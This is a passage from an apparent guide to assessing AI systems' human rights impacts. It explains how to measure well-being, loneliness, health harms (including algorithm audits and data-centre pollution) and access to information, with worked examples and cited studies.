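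For loneliness, most researchers use a version of the UCLA Loneliness Scale. The full scale has 20 items. In a common three-item short form, respondents report how often they feel that they lack companionship, feel left out, and feel isolated from others. Each answer scores 1 (hardly ever), 2 (some of the time) or 3 (often), so totals run from 3 to 9, and researchers often count 6 or more as lonely. Someone who lives alone and sees few people may still score 3, because the scale measures how lonely people feel rather than how much social contact they have.

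For its 0-to-10 questions on life satisfaction and whether life feels worthwhile, the OECD recommends publishing both the mean and the share of people who answer 4 or lower. The share is especially important in human rights work because gains for some people do not offset harm to others. Suppose five users of a product each gain one point in life satisfaction and a sixth drops from 8 to 3. The mean does not change, but the sixth user now counts toward the share with low life satisfaction.

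Small choices in survey design can shift well-being scores as much as a real effect would. People give higher scores by telephone than face to face, and seem to give somewhat lower ones online. They answer differently after questions about income or discrimination, so the OECD advises putting well-being questions near the start. Respondents should answer only for themselves, so a claimant cannot report her children's life satisfaction. The OECD guidelines cover only adults and older adolescents, and the OECD is preparing separate recommendations for children. The scales are used worldwide, but their evidence base is narrower. *Globally inclusive measures of subjective well-being* (Smith, Frieling and colleagues) reviews the concern that research has relied too much on particular groups in wealthier countries.

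### Which rights a well-being score can stand for

Article 25 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights comes closest to a right to happiness in international law. It recognises a right to a standard of living adequate for the health and well-being of a person and their family. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights adds a right to the highest attainable standard of physical and mental health. WHO-5 scores can therefore serve as an outcome indicator for the mental health part of this right. Data on people's satisfaction with their standard of living can support the evidence on social security, provided they are reported alongside records of actual payments.

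A well-being score can't substitute for measures of privacy, non-discrimination, free expression or the right to contest a decision. People under covert surveillance don't know about it, so their survey answers stay the same. Like complaint figures, well-being scores miss discrimination that victims have not noticed. In the invented benefits case, a claimant with savings might rate her life an 8 before, during and after a hold that the agency never explained, but the agency would still have violated her right to due process.

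Low well-being scores alone are also weak evidence that rights were infringed. A man who loses a benefit he was never entitled to, after a fair hearing, may be miserable for months even though no one infringed his rights.

### Adaptive preferences

People who have lived with deprivation for a long time often lower their expectations to fit it. Philosophers and economists call the result adaptive preferences, a term most associated with Jon Elster, and Amartya Sen made it a central objection to measuring welfare by satisfaction. In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), Sen discussed a health survey carried out near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers described their health as poor or indifferent, compared with 2.5% of the widows, who were among the most deprived people in that society. Sen attributed the difference to the widows' lower expectations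 rather than to better health.

Ratings on a scale from 0 to 10 can be hard to compare between people, because each person decides what a 10 means. A claimant whom officials have turned away for years may be quite satisfied with a system that holds her payment for only a month. If the agency compared satisfaction across groups, the groups it had treated worst in the past could easily appear the most satisfied.

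If assessors can dismiss any positive answer as adaptation to hardship, they can dismiss whatever poor people say about their own lives, and consultation becomes pointless. An HRIA can mostly avoid this problem because a person's entitlement does not depend on how she feels about it. The assessor can accept that a claimant is satisfied and still find that the agency owed her reasons for its decision. A workable rule is to open an inquiry when well-being scores are low or falling, but never to close one because scores are high.

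### IEEE 7010 and the proposal to extend it to rights

In 2020, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that writes technical standards, published IEEE 7010, a voluntary recommended practice for assessing how AI systems affect human well-being. A developer first analyses the system and consults users and other stakeholders, then builds a dashboard of well-being indicators, plans and collects the data, and uses the results to improve the system. The developer repeats this process for as long as the system is in use.

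Havrda and Rakova (2020), in *Enhanced well-being assessment as basis for the practical implementation*, proposed using an expanded well-being assessment to put ethical and rights-based AI principles into practice. They suggested measurements for eight themes, including privacy, accountability, fairness and human control, that other researchers had found in 36 sets of AI principles. Their example is an imaginary company whose assistant suggests games, reading and online content to parents and young children. The company consults parents, nurseries and local government, and watches for unwanted effects such as parents spending less time with their children.

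This approach would improve an HRIA in several ways. It makes the developer measure people's lives before and after launch, which Article 27 of the AI Act does not require. Havrda and Rakova also want comparison groups, such as a similar region without the system, so that the developer does not take credit or blame for changes that would have happened anyway. General questions can reveal harms that nobody listed in advance, because respondents weigh up everything in their lives at once. By 2023, close to 90% of OECD countries were collecting life satisfaction data in national surveys, so an assessor can often compare users with the population.

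As a way of assessing rights, though, the proposal depends on measurements that have little to do with well-being. For privacy, Havrda and Rakova suggest measuring whether users know which data the system collects. For human control, they suggest measuring how easily people can opt out of an automated decision or reach a human reviewer. These are good indicators, which OHCHR would call process indicators for particular rights. The indicators they borrow from well-being surveys are weaker. For fairness, they suggest measuring people's sense of discrimination in their neighbourhood, which would also miss hidden discrimination.

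A dashboard also lets people trade one indicator against another. If satisfaction rises by more than perceived safety falls, a manager may call the product a success, and nothing in a well-being framework forbids this. Havrda and Rakova warn that metrics lead to gaming and present their method as a complement to others. Well-being indicators belong in an HRIA as a complement too, to measure outcomes for a few rights and to flag harms that the assessor did not foresee.

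### Trials in which people leave social media

The cleanest way to find out whether a product affects well-being is to pay randomly chosen users to stop using it and compare them with the rest. Researchers had run seven such experiments lasting at least a week before the largest one appeared. Two lead researchers on the largest experiment had also run the biggest of the earlier seven, a four-week Facebook trial in 2018. It found that stopping improved an index of well-being by about 0.09 standard deviations.

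*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports the larger experiment. Before the 2020 US election, the researchers recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. They offered a random 27% of them $150 to stay off it for six weeks, and offered the others, the control group, $25 to stay off it for one week. Giving the control group a short break made everyone feel part of the same study, which makes people less likely to drop out or to give the answer they think the researchers want. Before and after, participants reported how much of the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious.

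Emotional state improved by 0.060 standard deviations in the Facebook group and by 0.041 in the Instagram group. A standard deviation measures how widely people's scores spread, and a gain of 0.060 would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. The Instagram result did not meet the researchers' significance threshold after they adjusted for the number of outcomes they tested. For comparison, they cite an average gain of 0.27 from psychological interventions. Exploratory analysis suggested that people over 35 accounted for the Facebook effect and women under 25 for the Instagram effect, which is a reason to report results by age and sex.

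In the trial, people who left Instagram spent all the time they saved on other smartphone apps. The trial therefore compared Instagram with those apps, and provides little evidence about the effects of less screen time. It also removed everything on each platform, including friends and photographs, so it did not isolate the effect of the ranking algorithm. To measure that effect, an assessor would have to keep people on the platform and vary the feed.

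Small effects in these trials do not show that social media is harmless. Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, compares existing trials with the one needed to test whether social media damaged teenagers' mental health. Existing trials study people who quit, often after years of use, but the concern is about people who join. The trials last weeks, but teenagers use the platforms for years. Most importantly, participants quit individually while their friends stay. If everyone's social life has moved online, a person who quits may become lonelier, and a teenager who never joined may suffer from the change too. Felton recommends trials that randomise whole groups, such as schools, and expects them to be useful for studying generative AI as well. He takes no position on how much of the decline in teenagers' mental health social media explains.

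### Chatbots and AI companions

In 2025 Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and OpenAI reported a four-week randomised trial with 981 people. They assigned each participant to one of three versions of ChatGPT (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) and one of three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended), and asked them to use it for at least five minutes a day. People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier at the end, socialised less and depended on it more. Although the trial was randomised, this result is a correlation, because participants chose how long to talk. Since everyone had a chatbot, the trial could compare the versions but could not measure the effect of having one.

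In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) blocked 625 American ChatGPT users from using AI assistants for either two weeks or a single day. Loneliness on the UCLA scale fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group, and the difference was 0.16 two weeks after the block ended. The two-week group also saw more people in person and reported more social support. The longer block had no significant effect on emotional state or broader psychological well-being.

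These people rarely used ChatGPT for company. Productivity was the most frequent purpose for 84% of them. Some wrote that during the block they had asked relatives or colleagues the questions they would normally have typed. An assessor of a general-purpose assistant should therefore measure loneliness even if nobody markets the product as a companion.

The estimate is fragile, however. Zhao and colleagues chose their sample size to detect an effect of 0.3, three times the effect they found, and studies that detect smaller effects than they were designed for tend to overestimate them. Only 74% of the control group completed the trial's final survey, compared with 86% of the two-week group. The researchers reweighted the data to account for this and got similar results, but reweighting can only correct for differences they had measured. Participants also knew that they were living without AI.

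Other trials found the opposite because they tested different products over different periods. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that people felt less lonely after short sessions with a companion chatbot. This measures only how people felt at the time, and they could still be lonelier after a year. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a randomised trial of a purpose-built mental health tool over a semester. Loneliness fell in both groups, as expected when people settle in, but significantly faster among those with the tool. A developer that surveyed only its own users would have attributed the whole decline to the tool.

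The evidence for longer periods is observational. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, for about a year and linked sustained AI companionship with lower well-being through less contact with people. Of the 1,182 people who answered the first survey, 439 answered the second. The researchers corrected statistically for the missing 63%, but the well-being of those people at the time of the second survey is unknown.

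The polling company Gallup has by far the largest sample. With the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital, it surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, as Gault (2026) reported in November in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*. A third had used AI as a companion, and they reported more loneliness. Gallup's researchers say they cannot tell whether lonely people turn to AI, whether AI companionship changes people's social lives, or whether something else explains both. Other factors could plausibly explain both. Young people without a trusted adult outside the family were much more likely to lack friendships of any kind. *New youth study points beyond phones in New York's mental health debate* (2026), published the same week, describes an international study that linked young people's well-being more strongly to safety at home,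 household finances and supportive relationships than to online habits.

Such surveys can overstate or understate the harm. When Allcott and colleagues applied the usual non-experimental methods to their own data, the estimates differed from the experimental result in unpredictable directions. The Gallup figures justify asking young users about loneliness, family and money in the same questionnaire, but an assessment can't use them to estimate harm.

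### A minimum set of questions

Eleven questions cover the three components, loneliness, and the part of life that the system is most likely to affect.

| Question | Score | What to publish |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with life as a whole these days | 0–10 | Mean; share at 4 or below |
| How worthwhile the things one does feel | 0–10 | Mean; share at 4 or below |
| WHO-5 (five statements, past two weeks) | 0–100 | Mean; share at 50 or below |
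| Short loneliness scale (three questions) | 3–9 | Mean; share at 6 or above |
| Satisfaction with one relevant area, such as standard of living or personal relationships | 0–10 | Mean; share at 4 or below |

The set uses WHO-5 for affect because the OECD's questions about feelings "yesterday" need at least 2,000 respondents, and preferably 5,000, for good and bad days to average out. Few assessments will reach that many affected people. In the invented benefits case, the model leads to 8,000 checks a year. If each hold lasts six weeks, only about 920 people have a payment on hold at any one time (8,000 × 6 ÷ 52), and not all of them will answer. The agency will have to combine several survey rounds before it can report results for smaller groups.

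These questions should come before those about food, heating and debt. An independent organisation should run the survey, because claimants have a reason to overstate how well they are coping if they think the agency will read their answers.

The OECD recommends collecting its core questions at least once a year, always in the same season. Yearly surveys are frequent enough to track a population but not to assess a new system. A developer should survey people before they first use the product, after one month, after six months and then yearly, with a comparison group answering on the same dates. Without the first round, it can later study only what happens when people quit. The benefits agency should survey claimants before it introduces the model, in the third week of a hold, and three months after the hold ends to see whether any effect has lasted. Both surveys have to follow people who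 stop using the product or give up their claim. A survey of current users would have missed 108 of the 439 people who answered the second Character.AI survey, because they had stopped using chatbots.

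## Measuring effects on health

Survey questions about mood, loneliness and life satisfaction can measure some of an AI system's effects on mental health. Assessors need medical records, death registers and sometimes an air pollution model to identify harms that these questions can't detect, such as a tumour missed by a scan-reading model or asthma attacks downwind of a data centre. They also need to know what the right to health requires, because many causes of illness don't infringe anyone's rights.

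### The four attributes of the right to health

The main legal text on the right to health is the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights' *General Comment No. 14* (2000). It describes a right to the facilities, goods, services and conditions people need for the highest standard of health they can attain. This covers medical care and also what health depends on, including food, housing, a healthy environment and health information. It does not include a right to be healthy, since no state can protect people from every cause of illness.

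The committee divides the right into four attributes. The table gives two possible indicators of each for an AI system used in care.

| Attribute | What it requires | Indicators |
|---|---|---|
| **Availability** | Enough working services, trained staff and medicines | Waiting time from referral to treatment; staff hours that the system takes from other services |
| **Accessibility** | Care within reach of everyone, without discrimination, at an affordable price, with information about it | Share of equally ill patients who receive the care, by group; share of patients who can use the service in their first language |
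| **Acceptability** | Respect for medical ethics, culture and confidentiality | Share of patients who knew that AI contributed to a decision; share who avoided care because of it |
| **Quality** | Scientifically and medically sound care | Missed diagnoses per 1,000 patients who have the condition; false alarms per correct alert |

The first accessibility indicator compares patients who are equally ill, because two groups can receive the same number of places in a programme even when one group is much sicker.

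Williams (2020), in *A Health Rights Impact Assessment Guide for Artificial Intelligence Projects*, argues that assessors should examine the whole health system, including its staff, finances, supplies and management, before a project starts. An app that detects skin cancer does nothing for the right to health where patients can't get treatment, and it may draw staff and money away from other services. Suppose a clinic can see 120 patients a month and receives 100 referrals. If an accurate app raises referrals to 200, the queue grows by 80 people every month. Assessors would see this problem in the clinic's waiting times but not in the app's accuracy figures.

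### Three routes from an AI system to someone's health

AI can affect health through decisions in care, what people learn and do outside care, and pollution from computing. Measuring each kind of effect requires different records, and the effects take different lengths of time to appear.

| Route | Indicators | Records | Delay before an effect shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions in care | Waiting time; missed diagnoses; avoidable admissions; deaths | Appointment records; later diagnoses linked to the original decision; hospital records; death register | Weeks for waiting time; months for admissions; often years for missed cancers and deaths |
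| Information and behaviour outside care | Share of people who choose the right level of care; days from first symptoms to seeking help | Trials with test cases; user surveys; health records linked with consent | Minutes in a trial; weeks or months in daily life |
| Physical footprint of computing | Emissions; pollution levels; estimated asthma cases and deaths | Fuel and electricity use; exhaust tests; air monitors; population and death rates | Hours for emissions; years for many deaths |

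An avoidable admission is a hospital stay that good earlier care would usually have prevented, for example after an asthma attack.

The model in the invented benefits case makes no medical decisions, but it can still damage health if claimants skip meals or medicine while the agency holds their payments. Hospital admissions would be a poor indicator of this harm. Suppose one claimant in ten has an emergency admission in a normal year. Among the 4,000 eligible people with a six-week hold, the agency would expect about 46 admissions during the holds (4,000 × 0.1 × 6 ÷ 52). If the holds raised the rate by a fifth, there would be about nine more admissions. Chance can easily move a count of 46 by up to 13 in either direction, so the agency would probably miss the increase. The share of surveyed claimants who went without medicine would respond sooner and more strongly.

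### Disability-adjusted life years

Health economists often combine deaths and illness in one unit, the disability-adjusted life year (DALY). One DALY is one lost year of healthy life. The calculation has two parts:

DALYs = years of life lost + years lived with disability

To calculate the years of life lost to early death, the assessor multiplies the number of deaths at each age by the years that people of that age could still expect to live, then adds the results. To calculate the years lived with disability, the assessor multiplies the number of cases by their average duration in years and by a disability weight, which runs from 0 (full health) to 1 (as bad as death). Researchers derive the weights from surveys in which people compare descriptions of health problems.

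Suppose a hospital's triage model delays treatment, and two patients die at 60, when they could have expected to live another 25 years. Forty others live for five years with a complication that has a disability weight of 0.2. The deaths account for 50 DALYs (2 × 25) and the complications for 40 (40 × 5 × 0.2), for a total of 90.

Disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) are useful for comparing a safeguard that prevents deaths with one that prevents long illnesses, but they are a poor basis for judging whether anyone's rights were infringed. A total of 90 DALYs could come from several deaths, or from a mild condition with a disability weight of 0.005 that affects 18,000 people for a year. The death of an 85-year-old also counts for far less than the death of a 60-year-old, although both have the same right to care. An assessor who uses DALYs should therefore also publish the numbers of deaths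 and cases separately. DALYs are slow to produce, because the assessor has to wait for the deaths or predict them.

### An algorithm that used cost to stand for illness

The best-known audit of a health algorithm shows how much depends on the choice of measure. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial product that US health systems used to find patients for high-risk care management programmes, which give people with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this kind scored about 200 million people a year. The patient data come from 2013 to 2015, so the results do not describe today's products.

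The researchers studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict how much each patient's care would cost the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their score was above the 97th percentile, and referred those above the 55th to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them. The researchers then used diagnoses, laboratory results and blood pressure to check how ill patients with the same score were.

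At the 97th percentile of the algorithm's scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the 3.8 among White patients. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia at the same score. Yet the algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so an assessor who checked only the accuracy of those predictions would have found little wrong. In the top 5% of scores, care later cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients.

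The two results are consistent because the health system spent an average of $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The algorithm treated this lower spending as lower need. All the patients had insurance, so the researchers pointed to other barriers, including transport, work and childcare, mistrust, and how doctors treated Black patients.

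To measure the gap, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a different selection. They replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the automatically selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. No hospital made this change, although people often quote the figure as the result of fixing the algorithm.

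The researchers also trained three new models on the hospital's data, each with a different target, and tested them on patients they had left out of training. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, 21.0% when it predicted avoidable cost from emergencies and hospital stays, and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions. The chronic-conditions model was less effective at identifying expensive patients, since its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the total-cost model. That difference matters to an insurer trying to save money, but much less to an assessor asking whether the sickest patients get help.

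Human review did little to correct the problem. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random within each score band. If doctors had chosen the patients with the worst predicted health in each band, the share would have been 26.9%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients across the country. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Working with the researchers, the manufacturer replaced the cost target with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, and the excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. This is strong evidence that the choice of target caused most of the gap. The test measured only how the new index ranked patients, so it does not show whether anyone's health improved.

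### Later evaluations of clinical AI

In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested a widely used model that warns hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Across 38,455 hospital stays, the model missed two thirds of the patients who developed sepsis, even though it produced alerts for 18% of all patients. Other researchers found that clinical risk scores can perform differently for groups that hospitals record under a single race category. Comparing only Black and White patients would not reveal these differences.

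Evaluations from 2025 and 2026 are more favourable, and the better ones follow patients after the decision. In a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, radiologists read mammograms either with AI support or in the standard way, with two readers. The main indicator was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors find between screenings and which include tumours the screening missed. In 2026 the researchers reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference could be due to chance, so the trial supports the claim that AI-supported screening was no worse, but not that it missed fewer cancers. The researchers had to follow the women for two years to measure this indicator, while results on workload and on cancers found at screening came out much earlier.

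In 2025 Robert Korom and colleagues from OpenAI and Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya, reported on a study of 39,849 visits in which some clinicians had an AI model that checked their decisions. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The two groups' patients did not differ significantly in whether they reported feeling better. The reduction in errors is good evidence on the quality attribute, but the study could not show that patients became healthier, and OpenAI, which supplied the model, helped run the study.

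When people use an AI system outside clinical care, an assessor has to test how they use it as well as the system itself. Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford gave 1,298 people written medical cases and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek help. Three language models identified a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when they received the full description directly. People who consulted the same models identified one in fewer than 35% of cases, no better than a control group that could use any sources it chose. Participants often left out important details or did not follow correct suggestions. The study appeared in 2026 but tested models from 2024, and newer ones may be better at prompting users for missing details. Developers should repeat the test with people to find out, because high scores on medical questions would not have revealed the problem in the 2024 models either.

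### Estimating the health cost of data centre pollution

Data centres cause air pollution through the power plants that supply them and through generators and turbines on site. The most harmful pollutant is usually PM2.5, particles small enough to reach deep into the lungs. Nobody can tell from a death certificate that a particular data centre caused a death, so researchers estimate the harm with a chain of models:

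1. **Emissions.** They multiply the electricity used by the pollution that the region's power plants emit per unit, and add the exhaust from equipment on site.
2. **Dispersion.** An air quality model estimates where the wind carries the pollutants and how much turns into particles on the way.
3. **Exposure.** They combine the added pollution in each place with the number of people who live there, often by age.
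4. **Response.** A formula from studies of large populations converts the exposure into deaths and illness.

Muller (2026), in *Measuring the Impact of Data Centers in the United States Economy*, uses this formula for the last step:

extra deaths = population × normal death rate × (1 − e^(−β × added PM2.5))

β measures how strongly the death rate responds to pollution. If PM2.5 rises by 0.01 micrograms per cubic metre in a population of one million adults, of whom 10,000 die in a normal year, the formula gives 0.6 extra deaths a year with a β of 0.00639 and 1.1 with a β of 0.01133. These are the low and high β values in COBRA, a screening model from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that is unrelated to the HUDERIA resources of the same name. Researchers then usually assign a dollar value to each death. Muller uses about $10 million, a figure derived from what people will pay or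 accept for small changes in their own risk of dying.

Han, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Health-Informed Computing*, used COBRA to estimate that US data centres caused $6.7 billion in health costs and about 430 deaths in 2023. They project costs of $11.7 billion to $20.9 billion for 2028, with about 1,300 deaths and 600,000 cases of asthma symptoms at the high end. The 2023 cost is only 1.3% of the health cost of all fuel burned in US power plants, factories and buildings, but households in the worst-affected county bear about seven times the national average burden.

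Muller's total for 2025 is much larger, at $24.6 billion, but about 80% of it is climate damage from greenhouse gases. Only the remaining $5 billion or so comes from local air pollution, which is less than Han and colleagues' figure for 2023 even though Muller assumes more electricity use. Muller's figure is lower partly because it covers only deaths, not illnesses such as asthma.

The evidence is more direct for a single site with its own power supply. Qiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center*, studied the gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, close to the Tennessee border, that power SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 data centre. They compared satellite readings of nitrogen dioxide, a gas that irritates the lungs and helps form PM2.5, with readings from the same days and hours in the two previous years. From April to July 2026, the extra nitrogen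 dioxide near the turbines rose by about half of the area's earlier average level, the most unusual increase among 656 urban locations since 2020. The increase grew as the company added turbines, and its location shifted with the wind.

About 116,000 people live in the affected area, which has no official nitrogen dioxide monitor. Of these residents, 76% are Black and 27% live below the federal poverty line. The turbines cause an estimated 4.4 deaths a year, valued at $49 million, with more than 80% of the deaths outside Mississippi, the state that authorised the turbines. A different air quality model gave 6.0 deaths, and a newer response formula gave 8.5. The satellite data provide strong evidence that pollution rose and of where it came from. The death estimate depends on later steps in the analysis, and it leaves out childhood asthma, ozone and particles that the turbines emit directly.

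### Criticisms of the estimates

The method has also been tested in a dispute over Vantage VA2, a Virginia data centre that runs on gas turbines. A study for the Piedmont Environmental Council, a regional environmental group, estimated that the site would cause $53 million to $99 million in health damage a year if it emitted everything its permit allows. The state regulator's *Stationary Source Assessment (SSA) Response to Health Impact Claims* (Virginia DEQ, 2026) argues that this estimate is at least ten times too high.

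The regulator is right about the emissions. In 2025 the site emitted 69% of its permitted PM2.5 and 47% of its permitted nitrogen oxides. An assessor should use measured emissions where they exist and report the permitted maximum separately as a worst case. Qiang and colleagues based their emissions estimate on the turbines on site and how much they ran, rather than on the permitted maximum.

The regulator also objected that the study's two models, COBRA and InMAP, are screening tools that cannot reliably predict pollution from a single site. In an earlier comparison for a different plant, InMAP predicted at least five times as much PM2.5 as the regulator's preferred method. This is also a serious concern for the Colossus 2 estimate, which relied mainly on InMAP. But the comparison covered only one location, so it does not justify dividing every InMAP result by five.

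The last objection, that harm is speculative where the air already meets the federal standard, is weaker. The regulator cited the EPA's view that effects become less certain at low concentrations, but the EPA did not identify a safe level. Michael Cork, the study's researcher, rightly replied in the Piedmont Environmental Council's *Clouds of Data and Pollution* that meeting the standard does not mean having no effect on health. The regulator also pointed out that the county is among the healthiest in the state, but that could remain true even if the turbines caused several deaths a year. The regulator acknowledged that it had no expertise in health impact calculations. *Emails Show Virginia Regulators Downplayed Data Center Health Concerns* (Wittenberg, 2026) describes internal emails indicating that officials moved quickly to look for faults in the study. That is a reason to check their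 arguments carefully, but the point about emissions is still valid.

### Whether pollution belongs in the assessment of one system

Pollution falls within the right to health because the committee lists reducing people's exposure to harmful substances among a state's duties. How much space an assessment should give pollution depends on who conducts the assessment and how much computing power they control.

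A company that builds a data centre with its own turbines should treat the pollution as a main impact. It can identify the people nearby, measure air quality before construction and install better equipment. At Colossus 2, turbines without catalytic exhaust controls produced about 78% of the electricity but 98% of the nitrogen oxides, so fitting these controls is the most useful safeguard.

Developers can often choose where to train large models. Han and colleagues estimate that a training run using about 30 gigawatt-hours of electricity, roughly the scale of Meta's Llama 3.1, would cause $0.23 million in health costs in Oregon and $2.5 million in Iowa. They also simulated moving work between one company's 13 US sites and found that this could cut health costs by 26% while slightly lowering the electricity bill. Carbon emissions are a poor guide to these choices because the sites with lower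 emissions tended to have somewhat higher health costs.

For the invented benefits agency, pollution is a minor concern. Suppose its model uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours a year, a high estimate for a program that scores 200,000 claims. At the rates implied by the training example, the health cost would be between $8 and $84. The agency's time is better spent on the 4,000 eligible people whose payments it held. It could ask its supplier where the computing takes place and whether the operator has assessed that site. The operator has to assess the site as a whole because many negligible shares of pollution can add up to serious harm for the people near a power plant.

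An assessment that includes pollution should report how many people the pollution reaches, who they are and how much their exposure has risen, and give the estimated deaths as a range. A dollar figure should not be the main result. Muller compares the damage with the economic benefits of AI and finds it small. If AI raised US output by 0.5%, the damage from AI-related computing would equal about 2.4% of the gain. That comparison is reasonable for an economist to make, but a gain in national output does not compensate a family in south Memphis for the air it breathes.

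## Measuring access to information

Suppose a benefits agency stops a claimant's payment and she asks a chatbot how to contest the decision. The chatbot might refuse to answer, give her last year's deadline, or answer well in English but badly in her first language. Any of these could keep her from getting the payment back. An assessor needs a separate indicator for each, because a chatbot that rarely makes mistakes may still refuse too often.

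### What the right covers

Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information and ideas of all kinds. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the covenant, interprets this freedom to include access to information that public bodies hold, and asks states to encourage independent and diverse media. The committee also says that voting information should be available in minority languages, in its guidance on the right to vote.

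A requirement for accuracy is harder to derive from Article 19, which also protects people who say false things and contains no general right to a correct answer. The case for accuracy usually rests on another right that the information serves. For example, the right to social security includes clear information about entitlements, and people need the correct election date to exercise their right to vote. The treaties do not mention checking sources either, but people who cannot check a source cannot tell when an answer is wrong.

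| What people need | Indicator | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| To reach the information | Refusal rate | Legitimate questions left unanswered ÷ legitimate questions asked |
| Accuracy | Error rate | Answers with a false or outdated statement ÷ answers given |
| Diversity | Source concentration | Sum of the squared shares of each source |
| Their own language | Language gap | Rate in one language − rate in the other, in percentage points |
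| A source they can check | Source support | Answers whose linked source supports the main claim ÷ answers that make a factual claim |

The refusal rate counts only legitimate questions because Article 19 allows some restrictions, such as those needed to protect other people's rights. For example, a chatbot that refuses to help someone forge a ballot has not denied anyone their rights. For a system that filters posts, the equivalent is the removal rate, the share of lawful posts it takes down.

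### Scripted queries

In a scripted audit, the assessor puts a fixed list of questions to the system and marks the answers:

1. Collect questions that people actually ask, from helplines, search suggestions and officials. Include some that rest on a mistake. Democracy Reporting International, which tested four chatbots in ten EU languages, asked how to vote by post in countries that don't allow it.
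2. Write the correct answers from official sources before looking at the system's answers, and list what a complete answer must contain.
3. Ask each question several times in a fresh session, in every relevant language and from the right location.
4. Save the answer, its links, the date and the version of the model.
5. Have two people mark each answer separately, and check how often they agree.
6. Repeat the same list on a schedule.

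de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, followed much of this procedure for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation. In June 2026 they asked six models 20 questions about each of ten US states, in English and Spanish, and collected 2,400 answers. For each state, 15 questions were ordinary ones about voting and five were leading questions based on false or disputed claims. For the ordinary questions, a language model first compared the answers with the official information, and then seven analysts did the marking.

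Keeping the list of queries fixed lets the assessor attribute a change in the answers to the system. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) points out that most studies of how often people encounter AI search don't separate changes in the search results from changes in what people type. It also puts Google's share of AI search traffic in August 2025 at 92%, so an audit of chatbots alone would have missed most of what people saw.

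Scripted tests don't reflect how people use chatbots, because real users add personal details, ask follow-up questions and have earlier conversations that the system may draw on. Hsu reports in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology are studying how answers about elections differ between users, but consider it too early for firm conclusions about bias or accuracy.

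Scripts can also make a system look better than it is. In Utah, voters should write a four-digit identification number on a postal ballot, but officials can accept a ballot without it by checking the signature. When de la Fuente and colleagues asked about this rule directly, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. Voters who have never heard of the rule will ask broader questions about postal voting. Of 36 answers to such questions, only nine mentioned the number, and only four of those explained the alternative.

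Companies often dispute which version of a product an audit tested. De la Fuente and colleagues accessed five of the six models through developer interfaces and acknowledge that these may lack the consumer apps' election safeguards. The assessor can settle the dispute by repeating a random sample of the questions in the app and publishing both sets of results. The product may also change during the test. For example, Google switched to showing only links partway through the test in States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections*.

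Small differences between models could be due to chance. De la Fuente and colleagues asked each model 150 ordinary questions per language, once each. In English, Grok 4.3 gave accurate and complete answers 66% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 64%. With 150 questions, chance alone could move either figure by about eight points. GPT-5.5 scored 89%, a lead too large for chance to explain.

### Data from real users

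Data donation starts with people's own conversations:

1. Recruit a sample of users, pay them, and explain what the study will do with their data.
2. Ask them to export their chat history or install a tool that records the answers they see.
3. Remove names and other identifying details on the donor's own device, and let donors delete anything before they send it.
4. Find the conversations in which someone was looking for information, and check each answer against the facts on that date.
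5. Weight the results to match the population, and ask donors what they did with the answers.

Donated conversations capture users' real wording, their follow-up questions and the effect of earlier chats. They leave out conversations that donors have deleted and people who refuse to take part, who may well be those with the most private questions. They also make systems hard to compare, because each system's users ask different things. Rare subjects yield few examples. If 500 donors each share 100 conversations and one conversation in 10,000 concerns a held benefit payment, the assessor will have about five to study.

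Providers have far more data. According to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026), about 10% of US conversations on Claude.ai on Election Day touched on politics, and more than 5% were about elections or voting. Most people wanted information, but for judicial races and ballot measures they asked far more often for help comparing the options or deciding. Outsiders cannot check these figures unless the company or the law gives them access to the records.

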